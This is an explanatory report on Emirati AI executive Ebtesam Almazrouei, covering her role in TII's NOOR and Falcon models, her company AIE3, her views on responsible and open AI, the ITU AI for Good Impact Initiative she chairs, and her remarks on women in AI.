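# Ebtesam Almazrouei on responsible AI and the inclusion of women, and her company AIE3

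## Who is Ebtesam Almazrouei, and what is AIE3?

Ebtesam Almazrouei is an Emirati engineer and AI executive. She led the development of Falcon, a family of language models that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released in 2023. She then left the institute and founded her company, AIE3. Since May 2024 she has chaired the AI for Good Impact Initiative of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. She also has a post at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and sits on Kazakhstan's presidential AI council and the board of trustees of the American University of Sharjah.

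Plenty of material covers Almazrouei's career, but most of it is speaker biographies and press releases, which people usually write about themselves or have written for them. The material on AIE3 is limited to its founder's name, an approximate starting date and a few sentences of description.

### Telecommunications and the move to TII

Almazrouei earned a bachelor's degree in communication and electrical engineering at the United Arab Emirates University, then a master's and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Khalifa University. The World AI Cannes Festival's February 2023 speaker biography, *Ebtesam Almazrouei*, describes her as the first Emirati woman with a PhD in "artificial intelligence for wireless communication engineering and computer science". This is a narrower claim than being the first Emirati woman with a doctorate in AI, because it covers only that combination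 of fields.

Before TII, she worked in telecommunications and smart-city technology for BT, the Emirati operator Etisalat and Khalifa University. According to a February 2024 biography from the World AI Cannes Festival, her subjects in those years were networks of connected devices, autonomous vehicles and drones, 5G, and wireless localization (working out where a device is from its radio signals). The biographies give no dates or job titles for this period. Her telecommunications background helps explain why ITU, a telecommunications agency, would know her. ITU later hired her as a senior AI consultant.

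TII is a research institute that the government of Abu Dhabi funds through its Advanced Technology Research Council. Almazrouei set up TII's AI department, the AI Cross-Center Unit. According to the festival's 2024 biography, she created teams there for computer vision, AI theory and algorithms, very large AI platforms, generative applications, and connected systems and data analytics. The biography also credits her with work on a supercomputer for training models.

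Almazrouei ran AI at TII when the institute built the models it became known for, but accounts of her exact position vary. In 2023 the festival listed her as director of the unit. Later biographies call her executive director and acting chief AI researcher, and some of the newest omit "acting". Most sources call her the unit's founder, but Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global Artificial Intelligence ecosystems*, an article from May 2024, calls her "Co-Founder".

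### NOOR and Falcon

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next word or word fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the right answer more likely. After many repetitions, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, fact and style, and the model can produce new text one fragment at a time. The numbers in the names Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B are parameter counts in billions. Bigger models generally perform better but take more computing power to train and run, which is why TII needed a supercomputer.

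NOOR came first, in 2022. It was a model for Arabic, which has far less online text for a model to learn from than English. Falcon followed in 2023, and TII released its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it to their own data, within the terms of its licence. With a closed model, users can only send requests to the company that owns it. Almazrouei's biographies usually call Falcon "open source", but "open-weight" is more precise. People can inspect and rebuild the whole of an open-source program, and doing that with a language model would take the training data and code as well as the weights.

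The biographies also contain many superlatives, which deserve some caution. In early 2023 the festival credited Almazrouei with leading the scientific team behind "the world's largest Arabic natural language processing (NLP) model to date". In May 2024 Gulf Today wrote that "she developed NOOR, the largest Arabic LLM, in 2022" (LLM means large language model), omitting both the team and "to date". Other versions call NOOR the first Arabic model as well as the largest. The festival's 2024 biography claims that the Falcon models outperformed those of "giant tech companies", but names no rival model or test. The most careful wording comes from the software company H2O.ai, which put her on a list of 100 AI leaders in 2024. H2O.ai's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei* ties its claim to a year, stating that Falcon 180B "became the world's most powerful open AI model in 2023", though this is still praise on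 an awards page rather than a measurement.

Almazrouei's record is substantial even without the superlatives. She headed the department, and every account of NOOR and Falcon that discusses her role describes her as leading the work. The biographies do not specify which technical decisions she made and which her researchers made.

### When she founded AIE3

In September 2023 Almazrouei was still speaking publicly for TII. On 8 February 2024 she sat on a panel about the environmental impact of AI at a festival in Cannes. The festival's biography of her for the event described her TII posts in the past tense and did not mention AIE3. Five days later she spoke at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in a twenty-minute session on AI and the capability of governments. Her speaker page on the summit's website, *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*, gives her title as "Founder, AIE3". This is the earliest dated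 mention of the company.

So she left TII at some point between September 2023 and early February 2024, and AIE3's name had appeared on a programme by 13 February 2024. In May 2024, Gulf Today reported that she had "recently founded" the company, which is consistent with these dates. Whether she started it before or after leaving TII is unclear.

She has given no public reason for leaving. Within that window, in November 2023, TII's parent council launched a company called AI71 to build on Falcon, as Cabral (2023), in *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*, reported for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. AI71 and AIE3 are easy to mix up because their names look alike and they appeared within months of each other, but AI71 belongs to the council and AIE3 is Almazrouei's own venture. The festival's 2024 biography does credit her with creating "AI and tech startups through a commercialization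 arm", but it doesn't name them. Nothing on record connects AI71's launch with her departure, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

Biographies also sometimes carry outdated titles, which makes it harder to date anything from them. In May 2025, more than a year after the festival had described her TII job as over, Gulf Today's *AUS board approves decisions focused on leadership growth* (2025) still listed her as executive director and acting chief AI researcher there. The article covered her appointment as a trustee of the American University of Sharjah, and the university's own announcement gave only her UN role. The newspaper had most likely reused an old biography. "Founder of AIE3" could be reused in the same way, so finding it in a recent biography would not prove that the company is still in business.

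### What AIE3 does

Gulf Today's article of May 2024 describes AIE3 as a company "that delivers AI solutions for diverse business and consumer needs". Later that year, the business news site Zawya carried a press release about the H2O.ai list that uses the same sentence. The two therefore count as one description, which probably came from Almazrouei or someone working for her. H2O.ai's own profile describes her as pushing "the boundaries of AI innovation and application" as AIE3's founder, but gives no further details about the business.

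Only one account has a different emphasis. *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*, an undated biography from the American technology research firm Constellation Research, describes her work as chief executive of AIE3 as "developing scalable AI solutions, building capacity, and leading industry-wide advancements". Capacity building usually means training people or helping institutions acquire skills. If it means that here, AIE3 might offer training or advice as well as software. The biography does not specify whose capacity the company builds, or how.

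All of this describes a commercial technology company. Neither AIE3 nor Almazrouei appears to have published a mission of promoting AI ethics or empowering women, or an explanation of what the letters in the name stand for. A reader could easily get another impression from the Gulf Today article and the press release, which both mention promoting "ethical AI" and "responsible use", sometimes within a few paragraphs of AIE3, but those phrases describe the UN initiative. Almazrouei may well bring the same ideals to her company, but that is a guess.

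Searches in English and Arabic turn up no website for AIE3 and no named product, client, project or employee other than its founder. The lack of a visible product is odd for a firm that supposedly serves consumers, but it would be fairly normal for a small consultancy with private clients, which can rely on its founder's contacts and may never need a website. The description "AI solutions" could cover either. A company can also hold a trade licence in one of the UAE's registers and barely appear in web searches. A register entry would show AIE3's legal form and registration date, but not whether it has any customers.

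### Her posts since 2025

By mid-2025 Almazrouei was working for the government of Abu Dhabi again. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU's record of its July 2025 summit in Geneva, lists her as a speaker in a session on AI in telecommunications. It gives her two titles: executive director of the Office of AI and Advanced Technology at the Department of Finance, and chief executive and founder of AIE3. So she kept her AIE3 title when she took the government post, at least at first. The date she started at the department is not public. The university's May announcement did not mention the job, which hints that she started around that time, but such announcements often leave things out.

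Almazrouei's trusteeship at the American University of Sharjah has the clearest start date of her positions. The board, under the university's president, Sheikha Bodour bint Sultan Al Qasimi, welcomed her at its meeting on 28 May 2025. According to *AUS Board of Trustees drives strategic growth through key appointments*, two other new members joined at the same time: Tony F. Chan, a former president of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, and Mohamed Khadiri, the chief executive of Bank of Sharjah. The trustees also appointed a new provost and approved the budget for the coming year at that meeting, which suggests that the role is more about general oversight of the university than about AI.

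Her seat on Kazakhstan's presidential AI council is closer to her field. In January 2025, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told AI experts in Abu Dhabi that he was establishing an advisory council on AI under his own supervision, according to the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State held a meeting with experts* (2025). The Emirati state news agency WAM reported in October that Almazrouei had joined the council, in a story that appeared as Emirates 24/7's *Kazakhstan Appoints Emirati AI Expert to Presidential Council* (2025). WAM put the membership at 16, including the computer scientist John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner; Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google; and Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister.

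The council first met in Astana on 1 October 2025, to discuss AI in education. Tokayev used the meeting to instruct his government to plan a research university for AI and a national system of digital learner profiles. Almazrouei was one of ten people who addressed the council besides the president, according to the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025). The presidency published Tokayev's remarks at length and nothing of hers, so there is no telling what she advised or whether any of it reached policy. WAM's prediction that she would play "a pivotal role" in shaping AI policy came from a news agency celebrating a compatriot's appointment. The council met again in May 2026|

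, according to the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the second meeting of the AI Development Council* (2026).

Meanwhile, her biographies were mentioning AIE3 less. WAM's story of October 2025 called her "an accomplished entrepreneur" and listed her posts in detail, but did not mention the company. The Dubai International Project Management Forum's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei* gives her title as "CEO and Founder of AIE3", but the biography that follows opens with the Department of Finance and does not mention the company. The page is undated, but it includes her seat on the Kazakh council, so it probably went up in autumn 2025 or later. That would make it the latest known use of the AIE3 title.

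In November 2026 she gave a public talk at Dubai's Etihad Museum. The Dubai daily Emarat Al Youm covered it in *«أول إماراتية» رائدة في الذكاء الاصطناعي توجّه رسالة لبنات الوطن* (2026), which introduced her as the Department of Finance's executive director for technology advisory, a different title from her 2025 one. The difference could reflect a new job, a reorganisation or just a different rendering in Arabic. The introduction also mentions her UN role, the Kazakh council and the Sharjah trusteeship, but not AIE3.

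This does not prove that AIE3 has closed. Newspapers shorten lists of titles, and a senior official might prefer not to advertise a private company. But no evidence firmly dated to 2026 shows it operating, and its last firmly dated appearance is in ITU's list of speakers from July 2025.

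## What does she mean by responsible AI?

For Almazrouei, responsible AI starts with giving every developer access to the technology and having the people who build it commit to using it well. After taking up her UN role in 2024, she also called for international standards. She made these points mostly in short interviews and conference remarks, which leave some important gaps.

### Access for every developer

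Almazrouei made her clearest case for open AI on 12 September 2023 at CogX, a technology festival in London, when she was still at TII. *Humanity can only benefit if AI is open to all* (Davies, 2023), published in The National, reports her argument that AI will do the most good only if all developers have access to it and can feed their work back into the system. Open-source software already works this way. A developer who can download a program can find its faults, adapt it to a local need and share the result, so the next developer starts from a better version.

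That summary is the reporter's. In the remarks that Davies quoted directly, Almazrouei said "the most important thing" is to develop and deploy AI "responsibly and ethically", while making it "accessible for everyone". She told builders to be sure that "your heart is committed to safeguarding the AI responsibility". This makes responsibility largely a matter of the builder's motives, and the quoted remarks include no check on builders who lack that commitment.

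She gave drug discovery as an example of what AI can offer, saying that a search that takes three years could take a few days. She named no drug or project, so the figures are best read as an illustration. They presumably cover only the search for a promising compound, which still has to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials. The example is about speed rather than openness, since a drug company could save the same time with a closed model.

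Ten months earlier, Cabral (2022) had quoted a fuller list from her in *UAE's future economy is well positioned to benefit from AI*. She said AI had to be fair, transparent and explainable, accountable, secure, and reliable, and had to protect privacy. She also said that existing privacy and security rules often did not account for what AI can do. She thought "government, developers, policymakers, data scientists and other experts" were responsible for finding and addressing vulnerabilities.

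The difficult cases are those where two of these qualities conflict. For instance, publishing a model's weights makes it more transparent but harder to secure. If so many people share the job of finding vulnerabilities, nobody in particular is at fault when one goes unnoticed.

### Standards and developing countries

By 2024 she was speaking for the UN initiative. In Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global AI ecosystems* (2024), she called for "responsible, inclusive, and sustainable applications of AI" that would speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's targets for 2030. She gave more detail that August in an interview with The National, Cabral's *Emirati pledges to focus on AI inclusivity in developing countries*.

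She told the newspaper that governments, NGOs, regulators and companies share responsibility for how people use AI, and that they should promote transparency and accountability in particular. She invited everyone with technical expertise to help "build concrete AI governance and standards", but did not describe any standard she wanted or say who would enforce it. She said the initiative was talking to "different organisations and international leaders", whom she did not name, and that they had responded positively on ethical standards and training.

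She spent more of the interview on developing countries. She said dealing with AI's challenges there was "crucial to success", and her strategy was to bring in investment, address differences between regions and expand projects sustainably. She wanted to find applications that contribute to each of the 17 SDGs and are "applicable, measurable and inclusive" whatever the user's region or country. "Measurable" is the most useful of these words because it implies that someone should check whether a project works.

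She was vaguer about dangers. "We recognise the critical importance of addressing potential risks," she said, adding that the initiative was working with experts to make sure people deploy AI responsibly. Just before the quote, the article mentions misinformation, hate speech and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), but those are the reporter's examples.

Almazrouei's quoted answers in the interview don't mention open-source software, the main subject of her CogX remarks. Inclusion now meant that people in every region should benefit from AI applications. That is a different goal from giving every developer the models, though she may well want both. A farmer, for example, can use a crop-disease app even if nobody in the country has access to the model behind it.

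Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made an argument that would connect the two goals. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *United Nations Open Source X AI Week 1* (2026), he told a UN event that most countries cannot afford to build their own language models. He warned that if all AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, those few companies will shape opinion and culture everywhere. He proposed a shared open model to which countries would contribute only numerical parameters, keeping their cultural data private.

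Free weights don't remove every barrier, however. TII's *Falcon 180B*, the page from which developers download the model, specifies at least 400 gigabytes of memory to run it quickly, which takes about eight high-end data-centre chips. The 7B version is small enough for an ordinary recent laptop but is much weaker. The 180B model works in English, German, Spanish and French, with limited ability in seven other European languages, and TII warns that it will not work properly in others. That leaves out Arabic and most languages of Africa and Asia.

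It is difficult to tell whether her view has changed since 2024. In her Etihad Museum talk of November 2026, she mostly looked back on her career and advised young women. On AI policy, she said that the UAE now has a strong presence in international discussions of AI, according to Emarat Al Youm. That remark does not bear on her earlier comments about open models, so the 2024 interview remains the better guide to her position.

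### What happens after release

Relying on a builder's commitment is a problem when the builder publishes a model's weights, because it then gives up control of them. Even if everyone at TII had the right intentions in September 2023, a fraudster could have downloaded Falcon and used it to write convincing emails to victims. TII would probably never have known, and it could not have taken the copy back. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can at least block an account, or fix a fault for all its users at once. Drug discovery has the same problem, because software that searches for useful molecules can also search for poisonous ones.

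How much this matters depends on how capable the model is. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) compares Falcon 180B with OpenAI's models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Falcon scored 70.6%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.5% for GPT-4. Anyone could already use a model about as good as Falcon through ChatGPT, though with OpenAI's safeguards. Publishing Falcon may therefore have added little danger, but that would not justify publishing a much stronger model.

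The Falcon paper also contains the best argument for her side. She is one of its 14 authors and is credited with leadership and writing, so it is closer to a considered statement of her views than a festival quotation. In the conclusion, Almazrouei and colleagues argue that developers should share language models "responsibly", and that open research brings in a more diverse community that can work together on safety and reliability. Outsiders with the weights can run tests that TII never thought of and publish the results without its permission.

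This outside scrutiny is valuable but limited. TII published an extract of 600 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from a web dataset of about 5 trillion, so outsiders can inspect only about an eighth of that dataset. Finding a fault also doesn't repair the copies that people already have. Users install security fixes for ordinary software to protect themselves, but someone misusing a language model has no reason to install a safer version.

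### What Falcon's licence covers

TII (2023) wrote its own licence for Falcon 180B, which developers must accept before they can download the weights from the official page. They must follow TII's acceptable use policy, and anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. TII can change the policy, and users have to keep checking its website for updates.

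TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) has only four bans:

- using Falcon in a way that breaks any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, or trying to
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming, disparaging or harassing people

The ban on illegal uses adds little, since the law applies anyway. The ban on harming living beings is so broad that, read literally, it would forbid using Falcon to design a mousetrap. No ban mentions cyberattacks or weapons, though the first two would cover many such uses. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), for the later Falcon 3 models, keeps the same four bans and is no more specific.

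Enforcement is the bigger weakness. A fraudster can accept the terms and ignore them. The licence gives TII no way to monitor use, so TII would have to hear about the abuse, identify the person responsible and probably go to court. The policy also doesn't apply to the smaller models of 2023, Falcon 7B and 40B, which are the easiest to run. TII released them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has no acceptable use policy.

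TII kept tighter control over who can sell access to Falcon 180B. A company that wants to offer the model to other developers as an online service needs TII's permission and a separate licence. TII can enforce this rule more easily because a hosting business has to advertise, and it could also use the rule to turn away careless hosts. But a developer who cannot afford the hardware needs a host, so the rule is in tension with the goal of access for everyone. The European think tank Open Future argues in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* that TII's licensing terms break the open-source standard even though TII promoted the release as open. It compares Falcon with Meta's Llama 2, which it considers a prime case of "openwashing".

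### Safeguards before release

On Falcon's download page, TII warns that the model "will carry the stereotypes and biases commonly encountered online", because it learned from text representative of the web. TII also lists "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as outside the model's intended scope. In the paper, Almazrouei and colleagues "strongly recommend" that anyone deploying Falcon first add guardrails, such as input and output filters, and test for bias and harm in their particular use.

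The paper's own tests mainly measured ability, using 18 language tasks and one programming task. On harm, its summary of the model describes a check of the training data, which found about as much toxic text as in The Pile, a widely used collection. The researchers acknowledged that this check counted only "rude or disrespectful" content and missed social bias and other kinds of harm. A polite model could still, for example, rank job applicants by ethnicity.

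Publishing a mostly raw model with warnings is a reasonable way to serve researchers, the main intended users. But it leaves much of the safety work to whoever deploys the model, whereas at CogX Almazrouei had asked for commitment from the people who build it.

Before release, builders can also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to refuse harmful requests. The Falcon paper mentions this as a possible way to make the models more robust to hostile users, but leaves it for later work. However, anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can train it further and weaken the refusals. Builders can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal.

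Leaving material out probably won't be enough by itself. Hacking, for example, draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. A determined user could also restore some of the missing material through further training.

### Questions she leaves open

Almazrouei is clear about who should benefit from AI and which qualities it should have, but much less clear about what should happen when something goes wrong. She calls for accountability, but in her quoted remarks she doesn't say whether the developer who trained an open model, the company that adapted it or the person who used it should pay if it causes harm. In its licence for Falcon 180B, TII supplies the model "as is", makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and excludes its own liability for damages as far as the law allows.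 These terms leave the developer with very little of the risk, though they are common in software licences and nothing shows that Almazrouei chose them.

She also doesn't specify which tests a model should pass before release, or who should run them. Her 2022 list could be a starting point, but someone would have to choose a measurement and a minimum score for release to make "fair" or "secure" a requirement.

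If Almazrouei meant "accessible for everyone" literally and was referring to model weights, the phrase suggests that no model should stay closed. She may have meant only that everyone should be able to use AI, which a closed model could also allow through a cheap or free service. TII put its largest 2023 model under stricter terms than the smaller ones, for reasons that could as easily have been commercial as ethical. In her remarks, she doesn't identify a level of capability or risk at which she would want a developer to keep the weights private.

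## What has the UN initiative she chairs done?

The AI for Good Impact Initiative has run competitions, training schemes and regional conferences. ITU has published plenty of figures on how many people took part, but almost nothing on how anyone benefited. The funding ITU reports for AI for Good is far below the 20 million Swiss francs (CHF) a year that the initiative set out to raise.

### Who runs it

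AI for Good is an ITU programme that began in 2017 and holds an annual summit in Geneva. Sponsors were already funding it when ITU created the Impact Initiative to raise larger sums. In November 2024, AI for Good said the new initiative would "scale its ongoing activities" with contributions in the millions from governments, foundations, companies and family offices (firms that manage a rich family's money). So the initiative is partly a fundraising drive and partly a new name for work ITU was already doing. Its effect is hard to judge because some of its programmes might have gone ahead without it.

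Donors can choose a project or an SDG to support, or bring a project of their own. AI for Good wants the projects to be inclusive, scalable, repeatable, sustainable and measurable, by which it means "transparent, quantifiable impact".

Almazrouei chairs the initiative's board, the Executive Impact Circle. According to Gulf Today, its members are senior people from government, NGOs, industry and academia, and it sets the initiative's vision and strategy. The trade show AI Expo Africa names Britain's Princess Beatrice as another member. ITU doesn't appear to have published a full membership list, minutes or decision-making rules, so it is unclear whether the circle chooses projects or only gives general guidance.

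The chair's powers are just as unclear. She can lead the board, speak for the initiative and seek donations, but no public document gives her control over ITU's budget or staff. The board also has less to decide when donors earmark their gifts. ITU's employees and consultants do most of the visible work. In December 2025, ITU's Secretary-General described the initiative's programmes to member states in the *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) without naming Almazrouei or the circle.

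### Her appointment and the first pledges

ITU presented the initiative on 30 May 2024 in a twenty-minute session at that year's Geneva summit, where it also announced Almazrouei's appointment. In a written statement, she called AI "a unique opportunity to accelerate progress" towards the SDGs.

Her speech appears in Digital Watch's *AI for Good Impact Initiative*, a machine-made transcript that garbles some passages and mislabels some speakers. She said she was "fully committed" to the role and called for shared computing resources, inclusive governance and training. She imagined AI detecting diseases earlier and tailoring lessons to the children in each classroom. She said that governance and projects that are "scalable, repeatable, measurable" were missing. She then interviewed Princess Beatrice about teaching people to understand AI. Frederic Werner, ITU's head of strategy and operations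 for AI for Good, also hosted the session.

That day, Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the initiative's official cloud partner and, according to AI Expo Africa, donated cloud credits, which pay for computing time. CEIMIA, a Montreal non-profit that the Canadian government supports, also promised 1,000 hours of mentoring and 30% of the grant money in a new Responsible AI Impact Fund. CEIMIA's director put that share at $3 million or more, which implies about $10 million in grants overall. The speakers did not say how much of this the fund had raised.

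The outcome of the pledge is unclear. ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2024* (2025) lists CHF 30,000 from CEIMIA, and the list for 2025 has nothing from it. CEIMIA may still have kept its promise, because the lists cover only cash that ITU received and the fund could pay projects directly. But ITU's December 2025 report does not mention the fund, though grants of that size would have been worth including.

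### How much money came in

In 2024, ITU received CHF 33.8 million in voluntary contributions and sponsorships for all its work. It listed the money by donor rather than by purpose, so AI for Good's share cannot be calculated.

The following year's list, ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026), is more useful because it gives a purpose for each payment, though no entry names the Impact Initiative. Entries labelled AI for Good add up to about CHF 2.9 million, nearly all of it sponsorship of the Geneva summit. Google and South Korea also gave about CHF 886,000 for the AI Skills Coalition, a training scheme that ITU counts as part of the initiative. Together these come to about CHF 3.8 million, just under a fifth of the annual target.

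Even this probably credits the initiative with too much, since the summit is older and already had sponsors. But the total leaves out cloud credits, mentoring and any money that donors paid directly to projects. The target was ambitious. ITU received CHF 24.5 million from all donors for all purposes in 2025, and the initiative hoped to raise about four-fifths as much by itself.

The largest summit sponsors that year were the Swiss foreign ministry, with CHF 260,000, and the law firm DLA Piper, with CHF 250,000. TII, Almazrouei's former employer, and China Telecom each gave CHF 187,500, which suggests a standard sponsorship package.

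### Training, contests and conferences

The AI Skills Coalition is one of several programmes ITU lists under the initiative. In July 2025, ITU (2025) said the coalition aimed to train 10,000 people that year. The December report describes the coalition and its ambassador, the musician will.i.am, but doesn't include the number of people trained.

The Young AI Leaders Community, for people aged 18 to 30, had more than 650 members in over 100 hubs across 50 countries by then, or about six people per hub. The Robotics for Good Youth Challenge had over 7,500 participants from 40 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Impact Awards*. Teams built robots for disaster response, and food security was the next theme. A contest like this may well teach children a lot about engineering, but the number of participants doesn't show how much they learned or whether anyone has used their designs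 in a disaster.

The initiative also began holding regional conferences in 2025. AI for Good Impact India took place in New Delhi on 10 October. India's telecom secretary, Neeraj Mittal, and ITU's Bilel Jamoussi opened it (News On AIR, *DoT, ITU Highlight Responsible AI Innovation, Governance, and Global Cooperation*, 2025).

AI for Good Impact Africa followed in Johannesburg at the end of the month, alongside AI Expo Africa. TechUncode's *AI for Good Impact Africa 2025* (2025) describes a two-day event with "hundreds" of people. There, ITU launched a contest to build Kiswahili speech recognition small enough to run on a user's own device, which could be valuable where internet access is poor or expensive. AI Expo Africa wrote that it would give digital access to over 100 million people, but that is an estimate of how many people might benefit, made before anyone had built the software.

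Almazrouei's best-documented contribution that autumn was a video message to an industry forum in Beijing on 24 September 2025, in which she announced a steering committee for the initiative. According to an AI for Good article, Vishnu Ram OV, a consultant at ITU, presented the initiative's projects there, and ITU's Yapeng Wang led a discussion of the committee's direction with panellists from Swisscom, Visa, AWS and the People-Centered Internet, a non-profit. The article doesn't identify the committee's members or explain how its job differs from the Executive Impact Circle's.

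ITU also collects examples of useful AI through a related project, Innovate for Impact. The project received 234 submissions in 2025, according to ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025). Its report features 160 use cases from 32 countries, according to UN DESA's *Harnessing the Power of AI to Advance Social Progress* (2025). A 32-member advisory committee reviews submissions and advises on which to pilot. These collections can give a health ministry ideas, but a description of an application is not evidence that it works. Despite its title, ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2026) describes itself as a survey of technology, governance trends and use cases rather than an evaluation of the initiative.

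### The Innovation Factory

The Innovation Factory is a year-long competition for AI start-ups. They pitch at online and in-person sessions, receive mentoring and meet investors, and the finalists compete at the Geneva summit. PR Newswire's July 2026 press release, available in Japanese as *ITUのAI for Good Lab、開発途上国で責任あるAIの大規模展開を支援するため発足* (2026), gives two figures for the competition's size. A photo caption gives more than 1,000 start-ups from over 80 countries, while the main text gives more than 200 from 88 countries. The higher figure might include every applicant, but the release doesn't explain the difference. Neither figure shows how many start-ups found investors or customers.

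The 2026 winner was Nearpays, a Nigerian company whose app turns a phone into a card terminal, so that a small shop doesn't have to buy one. The app also works offline. Nearpays won the pitching contest in Johannesburg, as BusinessDay reported, and then the Geneva final on 9 July 2026. Ele-vate AI Africa had won the final the year before, so Mais Afrika's *Nigeria* seems to be wrong in calling Nearpays the first African start-up to win it.

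Ele-vate's product, MamaMate, is also the better one to follow because its results have had more time to appear. It is a pocket-sized, voice-operated device that gives new mothers advice on baby care and nutrition in local languages. It works offline and charges from a solar panel or USB. The founder, Yvonne Baldwin, had the idea after finding her own first months of motherhood isolating.

MamaMate won the Innovation Factory's contest for women, then competed against three other finalists at the final in July 2025. Acosta (2025), in *MamaMate wins again, this time at the AI for Good Innovation Factory*, names three jurors: Almazrouei, Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels and Seizo Onoe, who heads ITU's standards bureau. They looked for practical, affordable ideas that could work at scale in poorer communities, and awarded MamaMate $20,000. This is the clearest case of Almazrouei taking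 part in a decision about a particular project.

Baldwin's team planned to add languages, train health workers and find partners who could help lower production costs. ITU does not appear to have published how many devices the company has made, how many mothers use them, or whether those mothers and their babies are healthier. Measuring the effect on health would mean comparing them with similar families who don't have the device, and $20,000 wouldn't pay for much of a study. Baldwin told Acosta that people talk a lot about scale and metrics, but "real impact begins with trust". Trust does matter, because a mother who distrusts the device won't use it, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy 50,000 of them would also need to know whether they improve health.

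### The AI for Good Lab

The initiative's newest project, the AI for Good Lab, is meant to help countries move beyond small pilots. ITU announced it on 8 July 2026, and *AI ambition to action* describes its three areas of work. On policy, the Lab will help governments assess how ready they are for AI and plan how to address the gaps. On skills, it brings together existing programmes, including the AI Skills Coalition and the Innovation Factory. On infrastructure, it offers data, computing power and open-source tools through a "sandbox", where a country can try out an AI system before relying on it.

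ITU had already worked on sandboxes with ten countries: Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It wants countries to build datasets that reflect local conditions and to share locally adapted open-weight models. If one team adapts a model to a local language, a clinic and a farming start-up could both use it without repeating the work. This is closer to what Almazrouei argued for in 2023 than anything else the initiative has announced, because it would give developers models and computing power as well as finished applications.

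It is hard to tell how much of the Lab was her idea. ITU's article mentions neither her nor the Impact Initiative, but the press release presents the Lab as part of the initiative's implementation plan. In the release, Almazrouei says that countries no longer ask whether AI can transform society, but how to use it responsibly, inclusively and at scale. She says the Lab will turn proven ideas into national capacity and measurable results.

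ITU gave no budget, deadline or numerical target in its announcement, so it is not clear what would count as success. The Lab dates only from July 2026, so it is too early to expect much. Because it overlaps with older programmes, ITU could later count the same start-up or trainee as a success for both the Lab and the Innovation Factory.

### Criticism from civil society

During the July 2026 summit, more than 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, wrote to ITU's Secretary-General about another new body, the AI for Good Global Commission. In their *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, they objected that academics and civil society groups seemed to have no real place among the commission's members or in how it is run.

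The signatories welcomed AI for Good in general, but argued that governments and companies should not shape AI policy by themselves and that UN bodies too often consult civil society after setting the priorities. They asked ITU to include independent members in the Commission, create a permanent way for outside groups to contribute, and explain how the Commission fits in with the UN's other work on AI. No public reply from ITU was found.

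The Commission is separate from Almazrouei's initiative, so the letter does not criticize her. Her board is supposed to include NGOs, which is roughly what the signatories wanted from the Commission. But without a published list of members, outsiders can't check which NGOs are on it or whether they have any say in how the initiative spends its money.

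## What does she say about women in AI?

Almazrouei says that state support has opened science and technology to Emirati women, and that young women should use it to learn, build skills and serve national goals. She has said little publicly on the subject, mainly in a newspaper interview in 2022 and a talk in November 2026. She is not known to have argued in either that a shortage of women makes AI systems biased, or to have complained about hiring, pay or funding.

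### The 2022 interview

Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, interviewed her ahead of Emirati Women's Day (28 August), when she was still running TII's AI department. The online version is undated, but it is probably from 2022, the year NOOR came out, because it mentions that she had led the team behind NOOR "earlier this year".

She said the country's leadership "considers women equal to men in every sense" and supports them in whatever field they choose. She said she chose her own field because she had seen that AI and networks of connected devices would be the next breakthrough technologies, and the UAE's 2017 national AI strategy confirmed to her how much they mattered. So the state helped her both by encouraging women and by backing AI, though its backing of AI would have helped a man in her position just as much.

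She said that women in her own department played "an equal and crucial role" in all its projects, including NOOR. "Equal" could mean that women made up half of each team, or only that their work mattered as much as the men's. Counts of the women on her staff and in senior posts would have made the claim much easier to assess.

The newspaper also reported that she was starting a community called "Women in AI and Science". This is the most practical step for women in the field that she is described as taking in the interview, but it is unclear what became of the community.

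### The 2026 talk

Four years later, the Dubai Women Establishment, a government body that promotes women's careers, invited her to the Etihad Museum for the second session of its "First Emirati Woman" series. She told young women with scientific or professional ambitions to keep learning, connect those ambitions to national goals and leave something that benefits society and later generations, Emarat Al Youm reported. She also linked the museum, which commemorates the founding of the UAE, with the steady support women have received as the country developed.

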